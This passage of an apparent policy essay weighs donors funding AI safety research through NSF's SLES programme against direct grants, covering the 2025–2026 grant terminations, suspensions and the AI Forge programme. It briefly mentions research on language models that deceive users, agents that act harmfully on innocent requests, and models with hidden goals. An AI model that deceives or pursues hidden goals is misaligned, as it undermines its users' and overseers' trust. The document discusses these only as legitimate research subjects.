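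Researchers also relabelled plenty of existing work as nanotechnology. Christine Peterson, who founded the institute with Drexler, complained in 1998 that "wannabes looking for funding" were picking up its terminology. According to *"Nano" a Gigantic Label* (2003), Mark Ratner, who wrote an introduction to nanotechnology, said that scientists doing small-scale chemistry, biology and materials science were using the name to dress up their research. In the early 2000s, most scientists working at this scale still thought of themselves as chemists or physicists, so the new name had changed how they described their work more than how they thought of it.

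Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, agrees that the money gave established fields a clear incentive to relabel their work, but rejects the idea that ordinary scientists simply stole the subject from visionaries. Many of the fields were much older than the initiative and had their own discoveries and leaders. In Jones's view, Drexler's 1986 book offered few details that a laboratory could build a research programme on. The fields never merged into one, and Jones expected them to outlive the label. Jones is a physicist who worked in nanotechnology and argued publicly about its direction, and presents this as a personal view, but it fits Granqvist and Laurila's finding that the initiative gathered existing research under a new name.

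Whether the money derailed nanotechnology depends on the field's goal. Physics Today's *US nano thrust tilts toward technology transfer* (2013) reports that researchers had made "huge advances" in developing and using nanomaterials since 2000, and that the habit of packaging ideas as "nano" had slowed. This was a success for anyone who wanted better materials, but the initiative did very little for those who wanted to build Drexler's machines or study how to control them. It may not have made things much worse for them, since most scientists had dismissed Drexler's ideas long before the money arrived.

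SLES was far too small to do the same to AI safety. The nanotechnology initiative averaged about $1.4 billion a year, roughly 140 times SLES's planned budget. AI safety researchers also have their own large donors, while Drexler's supporters could offer only small grants. Some of the best-known computer scientists share the AI safety researchers' concerns, whereas Richard Smalley, a Nobel prizewinner, led the criticism of Drexler. When Drexler and Smalley argued in 2003 about whether self-copying machines were possible, neither had one to test. Researchers can now test whether a language model deceives its users, so critics will find it harder to dismiss AI safety as science fiction.

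The comparison with nanotechnology is more useful as a warning about definitions. A physicist told Granqvist and Laurila that nanotechnology was "so broad that failure is not an option", because something under the heading was bound to succeed. The SLES call defined safety almost as broadly. With $20 million at stake, the worst result was that the donor funded some good robotics research it didn't especially want. If Congress spent billions on AI safety under an equally broad definition, most self-described AI safety researchers might soon be working on something else, and governments would consult them as the experts.

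### Do direct grants reach the same people?

By 2025 professors were winning private grants for AI safety research, and their universities were proud of it. This weakens a case that supporters of NSF funding could have argued in 2022, that universities would take the subject seriously only if an agency paid for it. *TDAI Faculty Member, Huan Sun, Attracts Funding from Open Philanthropy* (2025), an announcement from Ohio State's TDAI, called Sun's two awards from Open Philanthropy's 2025 call "competitive research grants" and noted that they were the university's first. One is for studying computer-using AI agents that do something harmful even though the user's request was innocent, and the other is for studying weaknesses in how language models reason. The announcement reads much like the ones that universities wrote about SLES.

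Private donors often fund the same universities as SLES did, and in one case the same person.

| University | SLES | Direct grant |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio State | Reinforcement learning; human-AI ecosystems | Huan Sun, from Open Philanthropy's 2025 call |
| Harvard | Theory of generative AI safety | Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, $1 million from January 2024 |
| Berkeley | Partner in two first-round projects | Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory, $2.6 million from May 2025 |
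| Wisconsin | Sharon Li | Sharon Li, from Schmidt Sciences |

Only Sun's grants definitely came from the 2025 call. Good Ventures' *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research* (2024) describes an award made three months after NSF announced its first SLES winners. The award funds research on whether language models form an internal picture of the user and of themselves, which is much closer to Open Philanthropy's concerns than most of SLES was. The grant in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025) followed earlier support in March 2022, so Steinhardt was already known to funders. Schmidt Sciences' *Sharon Li* lists Li's grant under its AI Safety Science programme, and Schmidt Sciences also supports Sun.

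Direct grants can also support established academics from other fields. Open Philanthropy recommended $1.65 million over three years for work led by Scott Aaronson, a theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, according to Longterm Wiki's *Research on AI Safety and Computational Complexity Theory*. Aaronson is best known for research on quantum computing and on how hard problems are for computers to solve. He is prominent enough that he doesn't need NSF's name to impress colleagues, though an unknown assistant professor might.

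These cases were easy to find because the donors or universities announced them, so they can't show what share of suitable academics direct grants reach. But they suggest that by 2025 donors no longer needed NSF to fund computer scientists interested in language models. NSF has a greater advantage with researchers such as control theorists and roboticists, whose work has little in common with Open Philanthropy's list of topics. SLES reached these researchers, but mostly paid them to continue their existing research.

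Donors can also bring in outsiders by paying for them to work with an established safety lab. Open Philanthropy recommended $1.1 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, for collaborations with external researchers on projects related to the 2025 call, according to Good Ventures. Academics who join such a project can learn about the problem from people who work on it every day, instead of inferring it from a call for proposals. Redwood can work with far fewer people than an NSF call can reach, but its collaborators are less likely to misunderstand what the donor wanted.

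## What happens when the agency's politics or budget change?

Once a donor gives money to NSF, the government's decisions about NSF grants apply to that money too. A new administration can cancel a project, stop payments to a university or drop a subject, even if the research is going well. When NSF began terminating grants in large numbers in April 2025, a three-year SLES award from the first round was about halfway through.

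### The terminations of 2025

On 18 April 2025 NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, published new priorities for the agency, and six days later he resigned. Under the priorities, efforts to bring more people into science had to be open to all Americans, without preference for any group. NSF cancelled awards that did not fit, including projects on diversity, environmental justice and misinformation (NSF, 2025). By 21 May it had terminated 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*. Nearly 200 of the terminated grants were at Harvard, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025).

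AAUP's *Guide for NSF Grant Terminations* explains that NSF normally ends an award early only after telling the university what is wrong and giving it a chance to fix the problem. In 2025 NSF did not accuse these researchers of wrongdoing, and it reasoned that they therefore had nothing to appeal. It emailed the university, made the award's end date earlier and gave the university 30 days to list its costs. It paid only for costs up to the termination date, so a professor with a doctoral student halfway through a thesis had to find the rest of the stipend elsewhere.

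People outside NSF helped choose which grants it terminated. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) describes messages from Zachary Terrell, who worked at NSF with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. Terrell apparently recommended grants for termination and used a list from the Florida governor's office. In May 2025, Terrell wrote that the White House had just sent a list of misinformation grants to cut. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, later told Congress that the White House was "not involved in which proposals get funding". When the messages came out, a White House spokesperson said Kratsios had been speaking for the science policy office.

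A donor who persuades an agency to adopt a topic can't stop a later government from dropping it. NSF adopted disinformation as a topic for 2021 after a campaign to interest it in the subject, but in 2025 it was cancelling grants for misinformation research. Those cuts should particularly worry AI safety supporters, because the 2022 campaign to interest NSF in AI safety copied the one on disinformation.

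Courts reversed some of the terminations. On 23 June 2025 a federal court in California ordered NSF to reinstate awards to University of California researchers that it had cancelled by form letter. NSF restored 114 awards at 45 institutions. The University of California has far fewer than 45 campuses, so the order probably also helped partners elsewhere. NSF returned the researchers' unspent money but kept the original end dates, so they had to request an extension to make up for lost time. A separate ruling in September 2025 found the terminations at Harvard illegal.

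In June 2026, Scott (2026), in *NSF grant data update*, put the unspent money from grants that were still terminated at $762 million. Scott works on Grant Witness, a mostly volunteer project that tracks cancelled science grants. NSF's $1.4 billion figure isn't directly comparable, because many researchers had already received part of their money.

### Suspensions and holds in 2026

In April 2026 NSF suspended 18 grants at Berkeley, which stopped the money without formally ending the awards. It accused the lead researchers of failing to disclose foreign funding. The grants were worth nearly $21 million, and the countries NSF named were mostly American allies such as Britain and Australia, according to Newsday. Several of the researchers said they had received nothing from those countries.

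Ross (2026), in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF*, points out that the suspended grants covered many subjects, unlike the cancelled grants on diversity. NSF had terminated two of the suspended grants in 2025, and a court had restored them. Ross, a critic of the cuts, suspects that the government was looking for a new way to punish a university system that had beaten it in court. That motive would explain why the suspended grants had so little in common.

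The same month, NSF's awards office put a hold on new grants to Duke, Harvard, Princeton and Yale. Garisto (2026), in *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities*, reports that the office had stalled 33 proposals involving these universities for an average of 91 days, compared with its usual ten. Reviewers and programme officers had already approved the proposals. About 85 per cent were in mathematics, physical sciences and engineering, so a politically harmless subject didn't protect them. On 28 May, NSF removed its note about the hold for Duke, Harvard and Yale. The White House denied that the administration was acting against the four universities.

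These cases show that a donor can't avoid every political risk by choosing an uncontroversial topic. A project on self-driving cars can lose its money because the government is in a dispute with the university that employs the researchers.

### What happened to the SLES awards?

The published totals show which teams were most exposed, but not whether NSF terminated any particular SLES award. The last column of the table gives inferences from events at each university, not confirmed facts about the awards.

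| University | SLES project | What NSF did | Likely effect on the SLES award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | Theory of generative AI safety | Terminated about 75% of the university's NSF grants in 2025; held new ones in spring 2026 | Probably terminated, then covered by the September 2025 ruling |
| UCLA, with Illinois | Systems that generate output step by step | Suspended grants across UCLA in summer 2025, until a court ordered it to restore them | Probably interrupted for a few weeks |
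| Berkeley, with Virginia Tech and with Penn | Power systems; unknown environments | Suspended 18 Berkeley grants in April 2026 | None, unless Berkeley's share of a project was among the 18 |
| Princeton | Cars and home robots | Held new grants from April 2026 | Little, because researchers could still draw on existing grants |
| Nebraska and Augusta | Autonomous vehicles | Apparently issued a new award number in fiscal 2026 | Apparently still running |

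Harvard's project was the most exposed, because NSF terminated three in four of the university's grants. With so many cancelled, the subject of a grant can't have mattered much.

The other teams faced a smaller risk, mainly from the wording of their proposals. Grant Witness' *NSF Summary* lists 1,043 terminated grants, including 85 in computer science and 417 in science education. But a stray word may have been enough to get a grant cancelled. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* describes a terminated grant on cells in the retina, whose proposal mentioned the cells' remarkable "diversity". Nobody has explained the decision.

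Some SLES projects used riskier language. NSF had announced that the UCLA and Illinois project would help "prevent bias and discrimination in AI technologies". The abstract of the Nebraska and Augusta project includes a promise of "priority consideration" for students from underrepresented minorities, the kind of preference that NSF rejected in 2025. But FindGrants lists a new award number for that project that seems to date from after the change, so NSF evidently didn't cancel every project with such a sentence in its abstract.

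To settle the question, someone would have to look up each award number in NSF's award search and in the Grant Witness database. Even a clean record would not be conclusive, because suspensions don't appear in public grant records, as Ross notes, and by May 2026 NSF had not updated its list of terminated grants for almost a year. The researchers are the best source, and a donor can write to them.

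### Can a donor recover unspent money?

A donor probably could not get its money back if NSF's politics or budget changed, unless the two had privately agreed otherwise. Open Philanthropy wrote that NSF would "regrant" its $5 million to research projects, and mentioned no right to a refund. Because a gift to NSF must be unrestricted, a donor would also find it hard to argue that NSF had broken a condition.

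Suppose NSF cancels an $800,000 award after 19½ of its 36 months. If the team has spent the money evenly, about $367,000 is left. The SLES donors planned to pay a quarter of the programme's cost, so about $92,000 of that would be their money. NSF keeps the unspent money and could presumably spend it on a different project, even one unrelated to AI safety. If the project ends before it produces results, the donors also lose much of the value of the money already spent.

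The donor may not even learn what the team had achieved. The SLES donors were to receive information from annual and final reports, but NSF waived both for terminated awards, according to one answer in its 2025 guidance. (Another answer still allows for the cost of writing them.)

A donor can limit the damage by giving the money in yearly instalments and stopping if NSF changes course. Amazon's arrangement offered more protection, because Amazon paid its share of the fairness programme directly to the universities. If NSF had cancelled its half of a project, Amazon could in principle have kept paying the other half.

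A donor could also hold some money in reserve to rescue good projects. According to Sundar's *Scores of Researchers Receive Termination Notices*, when Harvard lost most of its federal grants, Harvard computer scientist Krzysztof Gajos planned to use "industry gifts and other non-federal money" saved for emergencies. Another Harvard professor had ten students and postdocs, eight of whom were paid entirely from the cancelled grants. A few hundred thousand dollars within a month could keep such a group together. Direct grants would do this much better than another gift to the agency.

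### Changed terms for the survivors

NSF can also change the rules for grants it doesn't cancel. In May 2025 it began requiring universities that accepted an award to certify that they ran no diversity programmes that broke anti-discrimination law and did not boycott organisations with Israeli ties. NSF's *Grant General Conditions (GC-1)* (2026) applies to new grants from 31 July 2026, and to existing grants when NSF adds money to them. A team partway through a grant may therefore have to accept new rules to receive its next instalment.

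In 2025 NSF tried to cap universities' indirect costs at 15 per cent, which could have helped donors by leaving about 87 cents of each dollar for research, compared with 67 cents at a rate of 50 per cent. A court blocked the cap, and NSF responded by adding a term to new awards that would apply it if the courts later allowed it. Universities with these awards can't be sure how much of their overhead NSF will pay.

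Politics affects the choice of new projects too. In August 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to have political appointees review new funding calls and awards. By then NSF had started returning proposals that didn't match its priorities "without review", in some cases after reviewers had already written their opinions. A donor with the same observer role as the SLES donors might watch a panel praise a proposal, then see NSF return it before making a decision.

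### Budget and leadership

Congress has protected NSF's budget better than the White House has. The administration proposed cutting the agency's budget by more than half for fiscal 2026, but it fell by only about 3 per cent, according to Eos (2026). *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026) finds the same split over 20 years, with NSF's standing collapsing within the executive branch while the committees that set its budget "never stopped defending it". Widder has spent a career advocating for NSF, but the 2026 budget supports this account.

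A safe budget doesn't guarantee that the money reaches researchers on time. Eos reported in June 2026 that NSF had made only an eighth as many new grants as in 2025. The comparison may exaggerate the fall, since the fiscal year had more than three months left, but by August NSF was still on course for its fewest new awards in 40 years. NSF had also cut basic science programmes while moving money into X-Labs, a new scheme that was outside its normal grants and had no funding in the 2026 budget.

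The people a donor would negotiate with also keep changing. The administration eliminated the entire National Science Board in April 2026. AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026) reports that the Senate health committee's chair cancelled a vote in November on Jim O'Neill, the nominee for NSF director, and that the acting head is due to leave at the end of the year. The next Senate, controlled by Democrats, will probably have to decide on a nominee. A donor who spent 2026 agreeing on a programme with NSF's leaders might have to start again with their successors.

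NSF plans to close its whole social science unit in fiscal 2027, and researchers and faculty have sued to stop it (Spitalniak, 2026, *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit*). An agency that can close an entire unit can easily drop a $20 million programme.

### What NSF wants from AI research now

In 2025 NSF named AI among the administration's priorities, along with quantum science and biotechnology. NSF's web page *Super Intelligence* puts the agency's AI spending at over $700 million a year. The page has this title because an executive order of September 2026 directed the agency to use the term "super intelligence".

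NSF's emphasis has moved away from safety, though. When NSF announced the first SLES awards in 2023, Panchanathan said it considered safety "paramount to the responsible expansion and evolution of AI". In October 2026, NSF announced plans to use AI to speed up scientific discovery and to open an office that would test new ways to review and fund research. The office could be useful to donors because it plans to share its findings with philanthropy.

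NSF still funds research on the safety of AI, but now it does so for national security. In 2026 it launched AI Forge with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the American military's research agency, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that works on AI testing and standards. The programme has three subjects, according to NSF:

- **interpretability**, or making an AI system's behaviour and decisions understandable to people
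- **control**, or finding strong evidence that a model stays within set limits, and keeping people in charge of more capable models later
- **adversarial robustness**, or building systems that keep working when someone deliberately attacks them

This list is much closer to what Open Philanthropy asked for in 2025 than SLES was, and it includes the research on adversaries that SLES excluded. The professor with the deception probe would probably have a better chance at AI Forge.

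### How AI Forge chooses projects

In each round, AI Forge asks each university for one proposal of up to five pages. Riverside Research, which administers the competition, passes the proposals to a governing council. The council invites some of the teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners. Each winning team has 12 months to do the research and demonstrate the results to the council. In the first round, a project could cost up to $1.5 million, including overheads.

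That is four times the yearly maximum for a large SLES project. AI Forge also expects to issue a new call about every six months, with an updated list of research problems. A researcher who has an idea at a random time would wait about three months for the next call, a little less than the average wait between the two SLES deadlines. But 12 months is short for a professor who wants to take on a doctoral student.

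The rules on who can take part are stricter than in SLES. The project leader must be a US citizen or permanent resident, and other foreign researchers need approval before the pitch. These rules could exclude some strong candidates, since many computer science researchers at American universities come from abroad. But the programme expects teams to release their results under open-source licences, so researchers elsewhere should be able to use them.

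AI Forge doesn't appear to involve any philanthropic money. All the sponsors it lists are government bodies, including the Army, the Navy and US Cyber Command. NSF and DARPA consulted AI companies about the research problems and want them in the forum that guides the programme. DARPA tells them it will "help shape the verification infrastructure for the next generation of AI systems". AI Forge's public description doesn't name the members of the governing council, so it is unclear whether any company has a say in choosing the winners.

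A foundation that wants to support this research could fund teams that reach Pitch Day and lose, or pay for a second and third year of the best projects. But it might not like AI Forge's purpose. Erwin Gianchandani, who heads NSF's technology directorate, said it would "propel advancements in AI capabilities" for national security. Some donors want to slow an international race to build powerful AI and would not want to pay for military advantage. Others may not mind, since a method for finding hidden goals in a model works the same way whoever pays for it.

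AI Forge also complicates the case for the original SLES gift, because it suggests that the government would eventually have paid for AI safety research without a donor. SLES may have helped make the subject respectable at NSF, but there is no public evidence that it did. NSF links AI Forge to the administration's AI Action Plan and doesn't mention SLES in its announcement.

### Are donors any steadier?

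Private money can disappear even faster than public money. The FTX Future Fund promised large sums to AI safety and other causes in 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt that November, ten months after Habryka forecast that private money would stay plentiful. The fund could not pay many of its promised grants.

Open Philanthropy has been far more stable, but it long depended mainly on one couple's fortune. If they lost their money or their interest in AI safety, no legislature would vote to replace the funding. A foundation can also close a programme without explaining why, while NSF has to defend its cuts in court and before Congress. The University of California's researchers got their grants back by suing, a remedy that an applicant rejected by a foundation wouldn't have.

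NSF has existed since 1950, and its budget is so large that a small shift in spending can exceed a philanthropic gift. One per cent of its annual spending on AI is about $7 million, more than Open Philanthropy gave to SLES in total. If a gift of that size led NSF to spend $7 million on safety every year, the public money would be more than the gift within the first year.

Donors still make such arrangements. In July 2026 NSF announced $380 million for a network of automated laboratories, and the Astera Institute, a private funder of science, agreed to add up to $20 million (Moss, 2026, *Astera Partnering with the National Science Foundation to Support Open Science*). That is $19 of public money for each donated dollar, compared with $3 for SLES. NSF probably wanted the laboratories anyway, so Astera can't take credit for all of that spending. But Astera planned to help the winners share their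 data and methods openly, so it may get more influence over how they work than $20 million would normally buy.
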